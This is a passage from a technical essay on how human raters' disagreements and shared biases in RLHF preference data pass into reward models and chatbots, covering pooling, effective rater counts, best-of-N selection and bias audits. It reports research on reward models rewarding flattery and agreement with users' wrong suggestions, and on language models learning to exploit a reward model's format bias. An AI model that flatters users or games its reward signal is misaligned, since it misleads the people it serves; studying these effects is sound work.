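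A prediction of 66% is not necessarily overconfident for a disputed pair, since raters who split three to one give the winner 75% of the votes. But pairs with a clear consensus got nearly the same prediction, when they should have got a higher one. The model trained on every vote would match each pair's actual split if it had unlimited votes on every pair. It had only a few votes on each of several thousand pairs, and it apparently learned which features usually win but not which ones divide raters.

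A small independent study, *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), found a similar weakness. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. Their estimates correlated with a reward model's predictions at 0.80 for the 44 prompts with one correct answer and at 0.57 for the 106 with several. The difference is probably not due to chance, but the annotators were guessing what other people would prefer, and their guesses may be less accurate for subjective prompts.

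Hidden context can also come from the instructions that raters receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons made for helpfulness, for harmlessness, or for both. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied. The pooled model learned a compromise between the two standards that nobody had deliberately chosen. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the pooled model 25.1% and the harmlessness model 3.7%. But the pooled model was nearly as good as the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness, while the harmlessness model was no better than chance.

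### The case for pooling

A developer who deploys one chatbot has to settle on some compromise, and knowing that raters disagree doesn't tell the developer which response the chatbot should give. The chatbot often can't identify what kind of person is asking, and Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better anyway where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

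Pooling also limits the influence of a few extreme raters. Suppose 99% of raters have a weight of −0.4 for some feature and 1% have a weight of +50. The mean weight is +0.10, so a model that used the mean would favor a feature that almost everyone mildly dislikes. The pooled weight is −0.38, close to the −0.4 it would be without the 1%. The extreme raters might have a great deal at stake, but they might also be fanatics or have misread the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues are mostly critical of pooling, but they warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

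It's also not obvious that the average weight is the right goal, because we infer a rater's weight from how consistently they choose, which may not reflect how much they care. A rater might always pick the list out of habit, or waver because the choice matters to them and is hard. Counting each vote equally avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. If developers asked raters how strongly they felt and averaged the answers, raters would have a reason to exaggerate. Raters can also vote strategically under Borda count, since they can help a favorite by always voting against its closest rival.

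Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That may be a sensible default for a chatbot that serves millions of people, but critics reply that it rewards blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. They win only 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative, but a developer who always selects the highest-scoring summary would choose a medium one every time.

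In practice, pooling may still get most rankings right. Shirali and colleagues simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text and trained a reward model on their anonymous votes. Its rankings matched those based on average utility for 89.6% of test pairs, and for 93.9% when they trained it only on votes where all three types of rater agreed.

The defense is weakest when a minority has much more at stake and the chatbot could find out who belongs to it. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot could ask students about their family's income before deciding what to tell them.

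## When rater biases cancel and when they compound

Hiring more raters helps average out biases that differ from person to person, but it doesn't reduce a bias the raters share, such as a tendency to reward flattery. Choosing the highest-scoring responses then enlarges whatever bias is left.

### What averaging removes

Take a feature that ought not to count, such as flattery, and write rater j's weight for it as

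b_j = β + d_j

Here β is the shared bias, the average weight among everyone the developer could have hired, and d_j is rater j's deviation from β. The deviations average zero in that population and have a spread of τ. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) splits judges' lasting biases in the same way and separates both parts from chance variation.

If n raters do equal amounts of work, their average weight is

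β + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n)/n

Positive and negative deviations partly cancel, so the second term has a standard deviation of τ/√n. The first term doesn't depend on n. The typical error is therefore

√(β² + τ²/n)

Suppose β is 0.1 and τ is 0.42, the spread for prose in Community Alignment. The typical error is 0.43 with one rater, 0.17 with ten, 0.11 with a hundred and 0.10 with ten thousand. Asking the same people for more comparisons reduces only chance variation, which is already small in a large dataset. With 40,000 comparisons, it adds an error of about 0.01. (A pooled reward model averages choice probabilities rather than weights, but for weights of this size the difference is minor.)

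Votes can reveal how much weight raters give to flattery on average, but not whether that weight is a mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of reward models and AI judges. If we add some amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. The scores are therefore equally consistent with compliments making responses better and with compliments fooling every judge. Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal a shared error, because the error shifts all their scores together. For much the same reason, crowdsourcing models can't detect a bias that most raters share.

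An accurate outside measure of quality would reveal the errors that all the judges share, but a noisy measure's own errors look like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an automatic checker and a separate judge, and counting only the errors that appear when the judges are compared with both measures.

### When a few people do most of the work

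The formula above assumes equal workloads. If rater j makes a share w_j of the comparisons, the individual deviations add a variance of τ²·Σw_j² to the pooled weight. This is the variance we would get from

effective number of raters = 1/Σw_j²

raters with equal workloads. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, with about 40 contractors. Forty equally active raters with a spread of 0.42 would leave an error of 0.42/√40, or about 0.07. Now suppose five of them do 80% of the work. Each of the five has a share of 0.16, and each of the other 35 has a share of about 0.006. The squares add up to 0.129, so the effective number of raters is about 8 and the error is about 0.15.

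Published figures suggest such concentration is common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by browsing the web, five of 56 contractors provided around half the data. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), where workers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, about 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks.

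| Project | People | Work by the busiest | Effective number, at most | Error if τ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | About 20 did 80% | 31 | 0.08 |
| WebGPT | 56 | 5 did 50% | 18 | 0.10 |
| Red-team attacks | About 300 | About 50 did 80% | 77 | 0.05 |

The effective numbers are upper limits because they assume equal shares within the busy group and within the rest. The first row is also approximate because the count of 115 raters comes from Zhang and colleagues, while the 80% comes from the stage when Anthropic was choosing which raters to keep. The WebGPT figure includes answers that contractors wrote as examples, and the red-team figure is based on attacks, so the shares for comparisons alone could differ.

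Crowd work in general is at least as uneven. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the busiest 20% of workers did 89% to 92% of the work in three image-labeling projects, so the effective number of workers was at most about a quarter of the headcount. On the marketplace studied in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017), more than half the workers were active on only one day.

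Developers can limit the problem by capping each person's comparisons or by giving every rater the same total weight in training. In the 40-rater example, equal weights would bring the error back to about 0.07 if there were a total of 40,000 comparisons, because even the less active raters would have made more than 200 each. But the most practiced raters would then have less influence, and Anthropic had kept its busiest workers partly because their dialogues were sophisticated and varied.

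Unequal workloads do more harm if the busiest raters share a bias. Pay per task, for example, favors people who judge quickly, and they may rely more on surface features. Suppose the five busy raters give flattery a weight 0.3 higher than the others do. This would raise the pooled weight by about 0.04 if workloads were equal, but by 0.24 if the five did 80% of the work. WebGPT's contractors and the people who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues were paid by the hour, which removes that incentive to rush.

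Community Alignment has much less of this problem. It had 3,603 raters, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, though some completed many more. Even if uneven workloads halved the effective number of raters, the error from individual deviations would be only about 0.01.

### Raters who lean the same way

Cancellation also requires the deviations to be unrelated to one another. If any two raters' deviations have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

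τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each rater's deviation is the sum of a part shared by the whole pool, with variance ρτ², and a part unique to that rater, with variance (1 − ρ)τ², then averaging shrinks only the second part. The variance of the average therefore can't fall below ρτ², however many raters the developer hires. When raters have unequal workloads, the effective number of raters replaces n. The table shows the resulting error for a spread of 0.42.

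| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, five of whom do 80% of the work | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 40 with equal workloads | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 400 with equal workloads | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between raters' biases makes 40 raters about as useful as eight independent ones. A shared bias adds the same amount to every rater's weight, so a developer with a single pool of raters can't distinguish it from whatever else the raters have in common, and the spread measured within the pool doesn't include it.

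Hiring raters from several pools reduces the error that remains after averaging. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 raters in five groups of 200, such as the staff of five vendors, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Those raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Adding staff at the same five vendors could never raise that figure above 50, but dividing the original 1,000 among ten vendors would raise it to about 92. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters.

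In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the group as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges comparing responses were about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families, or giving them different styles of prompt, did not eliminate the shared errors.

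These figures measure whether judges are wrong about the same items, which also happens when an item is hard. The formula above concerns the lasting weight each rater gives a feature, so the figures can't be used as the correlation among people. People also haven't all learned from nearly the same text.

### Where a common lean could come from

Raters on a project usually read the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding and found that the examples in the instructions often followed clear patterns, which crowdworkers reproduced in the data. According to a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), InstructGPT's researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions "about edge cases in a shared chat room". A single answer there could change how all the raters judge.

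Raters agree more often on comparisons they have discussed. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on those they had discussed. They may have corrected one another's mistakes or merely adopted one another's opinions.

The best causal evidence comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people compared short routes taken by a coin-collecting vehicle in a simple game. People trained to judge routes by one standard, either the points earned or whether every move was sensible, followed it closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings, but it had no effect in a follow-up study where people had to apply their training in a new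 game, possibly because they were tired.

Giving all raters the same instructions can also reduce a bias they share. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", and its researchers think this explains why their models became somewhat more honest. But the crowdworkers still often preferred responses with broken web links.

Screening may make raters more alike if developers judge applicants by agreement with the company's researchers. Suppose applicants' weights on flattery follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and the researchers have a weight of 0.42. If the developers hire the half of the applicants whose weights are closest to the researchers', the new raters will have a mean weight of about 0.29 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. They will disagree less than the applicants did, but they will share a bias toward flattery that the applicants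 as a group lacked. A real test can't select people this precisely, so the effect would be weaker.

There is little direct evidence that this happens. The raters hired by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one subset of the task, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another, so the raters had learned the researchers' standards well. But InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less often than an unscreened group from the same vendors did (77.3%). Anthropic didn't select its crowdworkers by agreement, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

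Developers who remove inconsistent raters have to choose a cutoff. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found no natural cutoff in the PluriHarms harm scores, because inconsistency varied continuously, without a separate group of bad raters.

Raters from the same country may share tastes too. Anthropic recruited American workers for both of its projects, so any taste common to Americans would have affected nearly all the raters. The evidence that national tastes affect preferences is modest, since part of the difference between American and British raters in HUMAINE could be chance. Community Alignment drew raters from five countries, which should dilute the tastes of any one country, though all its raters came through one labeling platform.

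Working conditions are the most speculative source of shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The strain might come from other work, such as safety labeling for the same vendor, or from distressing prompts in the comparisons themselves. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

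Their paper proposes an audit but reports no findings. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and it doesn't show that strain changes which responses people choose. The researchers would test the idea by looking for preferences that drift during a session or shift in many raters at once, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters' preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, requires records that only companies have.

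They also calculate that if strain affected 20% of judgments and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response in those cases, that response's overall share of votes would rise by three points. Correlation between raters would affect how precisely we can measure this shift, but not its size.

### Flattery and length in HUMAINE

HUMAINE estimates a shared bias toward flattery. Prolific used an AI model to score how flattering each chatbot was in a conversation, then tested whether the more flattering one won. When its score was one standard deviation higher, its odds of winning were 1.33 times as high, or about 57% of votes if the two chatbots were otherwise equal. After accounting for each chatbot's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, or about 53% of votes.

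The gap between these figures comes from differences between models, not between raters. Suppose one chatbot flatters more than another and also gives better advice. It will win more often, and the pooled calculation will attribute to flattery some of the wins that came from better advice. Feature weights use a logarithmic scale, on which 1.33 becomes 0.29 and 1.12 becomes 0.11, so about 60% of the pooled effect disappears when matched models are compared.

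The pooled figure is higher than the matched one, so the more flattering models in these votes must have tended to be the stronger ones. Prolific attributes the excess to weak models that happen to be flattering, but such models would lose more often, which would make the pooled figure lower than the matched one. Flattery may also be part of the reason the stronger models were strong. In that case, accounting for strength removes some of flattery's real effect, and 1.12 is too low.

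With nearly 24,000 participants, individual deviations barely affect the average, and the confidence interval for the matched figure runs from 1.10 to 1.15. If flattery shouldn't count, the average preference for it is a shared bias, and adding participants would only measure that bias more precisely. The average doesn't show how much raters differ in their taste for flattery, and some may well dislike it.

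Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger figure. But if the model can detect from the text that the flattering response also gives better advice, it can learn to reward the advice instead.

Longer responses did slightly worse, with an odds ratio for length of 0.94 pooled and 0.96 for matched models. These averages could still hide some raters who like long answers and others who like short ones. Their preferences would mostly cancel in a pool as large as HUMAINE's, but perhaps not in one where five people did most of the rating.

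### Picking the highest score

A weight of 0.11 changes the odds only slightly in a single comparison. But developers use a reward model to select among many responses, and selection favors responses with a lot of whatever raises the score.

As an illustration, suppose a reward model learns the matched weights from HUMAINE. Substance, which Prolific measures by how well the response achieved the user's goal, has an odds ratio of 1.28. Flattery therefore has ln 1.12 / ln 1.28, or about 0.46 times, the weight of substance:

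score = substance + 0.46 × flattery

Both features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and we treat them as independent, which is reasonable because Prolific found a correlation of only 0.04. If we draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score, flattery rises on average by

m_N × 0.46 / √(1 + 0.46²)

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. The fraction is the correlation between flattery and the score. For 16 responses, m_N is 1.77, so flattery rises by about 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic most often drew 16 responses when it used this method to choose what its crowdworkers would see.

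| Responses drawn | Rise in substance | Rise in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.60 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.94 | 1.35 |

Selection would still raise substance more than flattery. But nearly four in five of the responses selected from groups of 16 would be more flattering than average, even though raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses only about 53% of the time. With the pooled odds ratios of 1.33 for flattery and 1.49 for substance, flattery would rise by about 1.03 standard deviations instead of 0.74.

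The growth slows as N increases. Afrin and Shihab prove that the amount by which a panel overrates the selected response grows no faster than √(log N) if extreme errors are about as rare as in a bell curve. The illustration also assumes that raters' tastes stay the same for extreme responses. People who enjoy one compliment may find a page of compliments ridiculous, but a reward model trained mostly on mild flattery might not learn that.

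Choosing the highest-scoring response amplifies the individual biases that remain after averaging just as much as it amplifies shared bias. Suppose substance has the same weight as in HUMAINE, about 0.25, and formatting should have none. With 40 equally active raters, averaging typically leaves formatting with a weight of 0.07, which shifts the formatting of the highest-scoring of 16 responses by about half a standard deviation. If five raters do 80% of the work, the remaining weight is 0.15 and the shift is about 0.9 standard deviations. The shift could be toward lists or toward prose, depending on what those five raters prefer.

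Reinforcement learning can go further than picking from a fixed set. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if training reaches its ideal end point, a change of Δr in the score gap between two responses multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/λ), where λ sets how strict the penalty is for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, a score advantage of 0.11 for the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses would multiply its odds relative to the other by about nine. Real training usually stops well short of that point, so the increase would be smaller.

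## How rater biases show up in reward models and trained chatbots

A rater's bias reaches a chatbot only if the reward model learns it from the labels and training then passes it on. Researchers have measured many biases in reward models and changed some of them by changing the labels. There is much less evidence about chatbots, and hardly any of it links a bias to particular raters.

### Reward models and people judging the same pairs

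Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features with 100 questions each. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. GPT-4o then rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that both would have the side effects of rewriting. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

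| What the rewrite added | How often reward models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Flattery | A little less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models matched people's preferences on lists but not on length, jargon or vagueness. A mismatch did not always mean that the models rewarded the feature. For example, people clearly disliked jargon, but it had little effect on the models' scores.

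The researchers also found that models disagreed with the majority of the three people 39.4% of the time overall. Part of this disagreement is noise in the human judgments. From the reported agreement rates, the three people were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, whereas three coin tosses match 25% of the time. People could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is better evidence, because random answers would pull people's rate toward 50%.

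The same study tested three general-purpose chatbots as judges. They chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore get more flattery.

### How much of the bias was in the labels

The people in this test had not labeled the reward models' training data. Most were recruited through Prolific, but the researchers did the ratings for vagueness. Some of the gap between the models and these people could therefore come from differences between them and the raters who labeled the training data.

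To check, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the one with jargon won 54.4%. The labels therefore showed a clear preference for lists, which the models learned and the new raters shared. There was almost no preference about jargon in the labels, which fits the models' results, where it was also nearly absent.

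The reward models' preference for longer answers is harder to explain. Length had about the same correlation with winning in the training labels as in the new judgments, where people mostly chose the shorter answer, so the models don't seem to have copied this bias from the raters' average choice. But a simple correlation can mislead, because longer answers may have won when the two answers were otherwise equal and still lost overall, for instance if weaker chatbots wrote more of them. Skywork also mixes several datasets, including OffsetBias, which was designed to counter biases of this kind, so Skywork's labels don't simply reflect what raters like.

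The researchers reduced the models' biases by training them further on new pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature always lost. After 750 such pairs about jargon, plus 250 ordinary ones, the models chose jargon about 26 percentage points less often. The corresponding rates fell by about 30 points after a thousand pairs about vagueness and about 15 points after a thousand about length. This is causal evidence that labels can change a reward model's biases, although no real rater is as one-sided as these artificial pairs.

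### Five reward models in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, four at or near the top of a public leaderboard and one older model. They mostly used questions with known answers, which avoids noisy human judgments.

To test the effect of length, they paired wrong answers to school math problems with correct answers of either about 170 or about 480 words. The older model favored correct answers more when they were long. Several newer models more often preferred the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. The direction of the bias in these models therefore depends on what developers did to the data, so we can't use it to infer what the raters preferred.

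All five models also penalized answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They rated a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was stated with doubt.

To test for a form of flattery, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored agreeing with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Moving the correct option within a multiple-choice list also changed the results by 2% to 28%.

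The strangest bias is toward the styles of particular language models. The researchers measured how typical a text was of each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. Rewards correlated with this measure at about 0.1 on average and at 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Few raters could recognize which model wrote a text, let alone prefer it for that reason, but a reward model could learn to favor a language model's style if that model happened to write many of the winning responses.

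The audit did not include the raters or the labels, so it can't show where any of these biases began. The researchers could mostly remove the biases involving length, doubt and position by deleting one or a few directions from the reward model's internal representation. This did not work well for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

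### Reversing the votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena provides the clearest evidence that real voters' choices affect a reward model. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate there by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In the examples they read, the refusals were mostly appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the winning response often contained the unsafe material.

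Anthropic's crowdworkers showed the opposite preference, and complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in their data. The crowdworkers and Arena visitors had different prompts and instructions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the raters themselves. Arena visitors also write their own prompts, so those who ask for toxic content presumably want it.

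The researchers trained a reward model on the Arena votes. It scored 8.9% on a safety benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. They then swapped the winner and the loser in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. With 1,000 pairs swapped, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects, including math and following instructions, did not clearly change.

Both runs used the same prompts, responses and base model, so the labels must have caused the difference. But swapping a vote both removes it and adds one for the other side. The researchers also chose which votes to swap by their content, so the experiment shows what a preference shared by many voters did to a reward model, but not whether a few voters were responsible for much of it. They didn't train a chatbot with either reward model, although they cite earlier work in which training on Arena data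 made chatbots less safe.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) traces format bias from preference data to reward models and then to language models. The researchers removed format biases from a set of preference data, then added biased data that made up less than 1% of the total. The resulting reward model strongly favored certain formats, and language models trained with it learned to exploit this. The effect was greatest for methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training.

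One busy rater can easily supply more than 1% of a dataset. Anthropic's 20 or so busiest crowdworkers contributed about 4% each. But one of them wouldn't necessarily have had the same effect as the planted examples, which all pointed the same way in data with no other signal about format. A real rater is less consistent, and other raters' votes count against theirs.

Fein and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence about this step. They had reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each math problem, before and after deleting the length direction. Deleting it nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A measurable bias in a reward model may therefore do little harm on some tasks. They did not train chatbots with the models, and they note that the starting model and training method may also affect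 how far a bias spreads.

### Training on raters from different countries

Raters might also pass on views that the training conversations never mention. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers seemed to acquire the same preference. Stanford researchers asked whether human raters' opinions could spread to models in the same way, which they called subliminal preference transfer.

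One study used PRISM conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversies. It trained a separate copy of a small language model (half a billion parameters) for each of four countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using direct preference optimization on about 600 pairs of responses per country. It then compared the four models' answers to questions from international opinion surveys with the answers of people in each country.

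They found no reliable transfer of opinions. The table shows how much better each model matched its own country than it matched the other three on average, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters' country | Advantage for own country |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

None of these differs clearly from zero, and we would see roughly the same values if the raters' country had no effect. All four models matched American and British opinion at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at 0.70 to 0.72, so the American and British models were bound to show an advantage and the Chilean and Mexican models a disadvantage. The British-trained model matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the Chilean-trained model did.

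The researchers did report small differences in style. On neutral prompts, the American-trained model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained model used more question marks. These were the only three clear differences among 22 features. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce three or more about one time in ten. A classifier given all 22 features guessed the right model 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American".

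This null result makes a large effect unlikely in this setting, but it provides little evidence about small effects or large chatbots. The model was tiny, 600 pairs is very few, and there was only one model per country, so differences between training runs could hide a weak effect. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the four models learned from different conversations.

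Ali and colleagues avoided that last problem by having everyone rate responses from the same set. Their models still differed slightly depending on which group's ratings they were trained on. They also checked whether training on ratings of one trait affected another. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no clear difference to the models' emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness instead of conservatives' made no clear difference to toxicity.

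The two experiments are compatible, because models may learn what a group of raters rewards without acquiring the group's other opinions. Both used direct preference optimization, so neither shows what a separate reward model would have learned from those raters.

### Other sources of the same biases

A reward model usually starts as a language model and can keep that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "Love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "Freedom".

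To rule out differences in the labels as the cause, the researchers trained Gemma and Llama reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. An earlier pair of reward models, trained by a different method, still differed after more than 630,000. The original language models showed the same leanings before any preference training, so raters could not have caused the difference.

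One-word answers are an unusual test, and the result may not carry over to long responses. But the audit by Fein and colleagues is consistent with it. Two of the reward models they tested had the same training procedure and similar sizes but different base models. The one built on Qwen favored users' wrong suggestions 24% of the time, and the one built on Llama did so 31% of the time. A smaller Qwen model did so 43% of the time.

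Raters can also express preferences only between the responses they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many chatbots and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's came from one chatbot asked for diverse values and differed more in content. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM participants disliked responses that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics. Declining lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Community Alignment's raters may also dislike such responses, but their votes would hardly show it if they saw few of them.

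A reward model trained on PRISM could differ a lot from one trained on Community Alignment even if the same people had rated both, which matters when developers compare datasets.

As we saw earlier, selecting the highest-scoring responses enlarges any bias left in the scores. The choice of training method also matters. When Ali and colleagues trained models on the same ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while another common algorithm reduced it by only 0.020. This gap is about four times as large as the one between models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings. Training on the average rating of each response also reduced toxicity more than training on the majority rating (0.229 compared with 0.158).

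### Retraining without some of the raters

The most direct way to measure how much of a model's bias comes from its raters is to remove selected raters, retrain and see what changes. A few experiments come close to this. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with the others, the reward model did not improve, but they measured its overall accuracy, not any particular bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests excluding inconsistent raters before training but warns that this may discard valid judgments along with the noise.

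*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar experiment on comparisons instead of raters. The researchers ranked the comparisons by how strongly a group of reward models favored the response recorded as better, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Sorting the data by rater would show whether the harmful comparisons come from a few people.

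In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 people in PRISM to match the US population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They trained a language model on the panel's judgments alone, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on everyone's judgments. The judge applied 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write, and chose the panel model's answers 61.8% of the time.

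Another of their results weakens this apparently strong evidence that the choice of raters matters. They also trained a model on all the raters, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn for the panel. This weighting gives the same training objective as using a panel, on average over all possible panels. If representing the population better were what helped, the weighted model should have gained most of the benefit, but it beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time.

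The amount of data may explain more. The panel supplied 5,737 pairs and the full pool 57,750. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model was trained on each pair about ten times as often. A third model, trained on 9,541 pairs from 230 raters whom PRISM had marked as representative of the United States, came second. The trained models therefore ranked in order of dataset size, with the smallest first. The order stayed the same when Sana and colleagues shortened training on the two smaller datasets, but those models still repeated each pair many more times than the full pool's model did. They don't report results for a random panel of 145 people, which would have shown how much of the gain came from having fewer raters and less data.

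A better test could use Community Alignment. Researchers would use half of each rater's comparisons to estimate how strongly that rater favors prose over lists, and keep the other half for training. They would then train one reward model on all raters, one without the fifth of raters who most favor lists, and several more, each without a different random fifth. All would start from the same base model and train on the same number of comparisons. We know of no published experiment that does this.

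Based on the spreads that Movva and colleagues measured, removing the fifth of raters who most favor lists should change the average weight for prose from −0.37 to about −0.26. When two responses clearly differ in format, the list would then win about 68% of the time instead of 74%. Removing a random fifth should change the weight by less than 0.01. If the reward model changed much less than predicted, its preference for lists would probably come partly from the base model. Researchers could then train a chatbot with each reward model and count how often each chatbot writes lists.

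## Methods that keep rater information in training

A developer who has kept rater identifiers can remove a rater effect from the scores or represent it by giving each rater their own version of the reward model. The developer can also have the reward model output a measure of how much raters disagree about a response.

### Removing a rater's habits from the scores

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), corrects for how harshly people rate and how widely they spread their scores. It leaves the reward model itself unchanged:

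1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. For each person with enough ratings (at least six in PRISM), fit a line that predicts their ratings from the model's scores. The line has a slope and an offset.
3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets really vary between people, after subtracting noise.
4. Shrink each person's slope and offset toward the average.
5. Use the resulting line to convert the model's score for a new response into the rating this person would probably give.

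Suppose Dina's ratings average 20 points below the pooled line. In PRISM, rater offsets have a variance of about 116, and a single rating has a noise variance of about 552. Averaging five ratings reduces the noise variance to about 110, so PEBS keeps just over half of Dina's observed offset and estimates that she rates 10 points below the line. With 20 ratings and the same average, it estimates that she rates 16 points below.

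On PRISM, PEBS reduced error by 8.58%, compared with 7.02% for personal lines without shrinkage. Those lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the pooled line, while PEBS needed five. With about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than the pooled line. Shrinkage with the right weights shouldn't do worse on average than the pooled line, so the weights are probably unreliable with so little data. Raj recommends using the pooled line until a person has given five ratings.

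A linear correction with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so a developer who picks the best of 16 responses for Dina will pick the same one with or without it.

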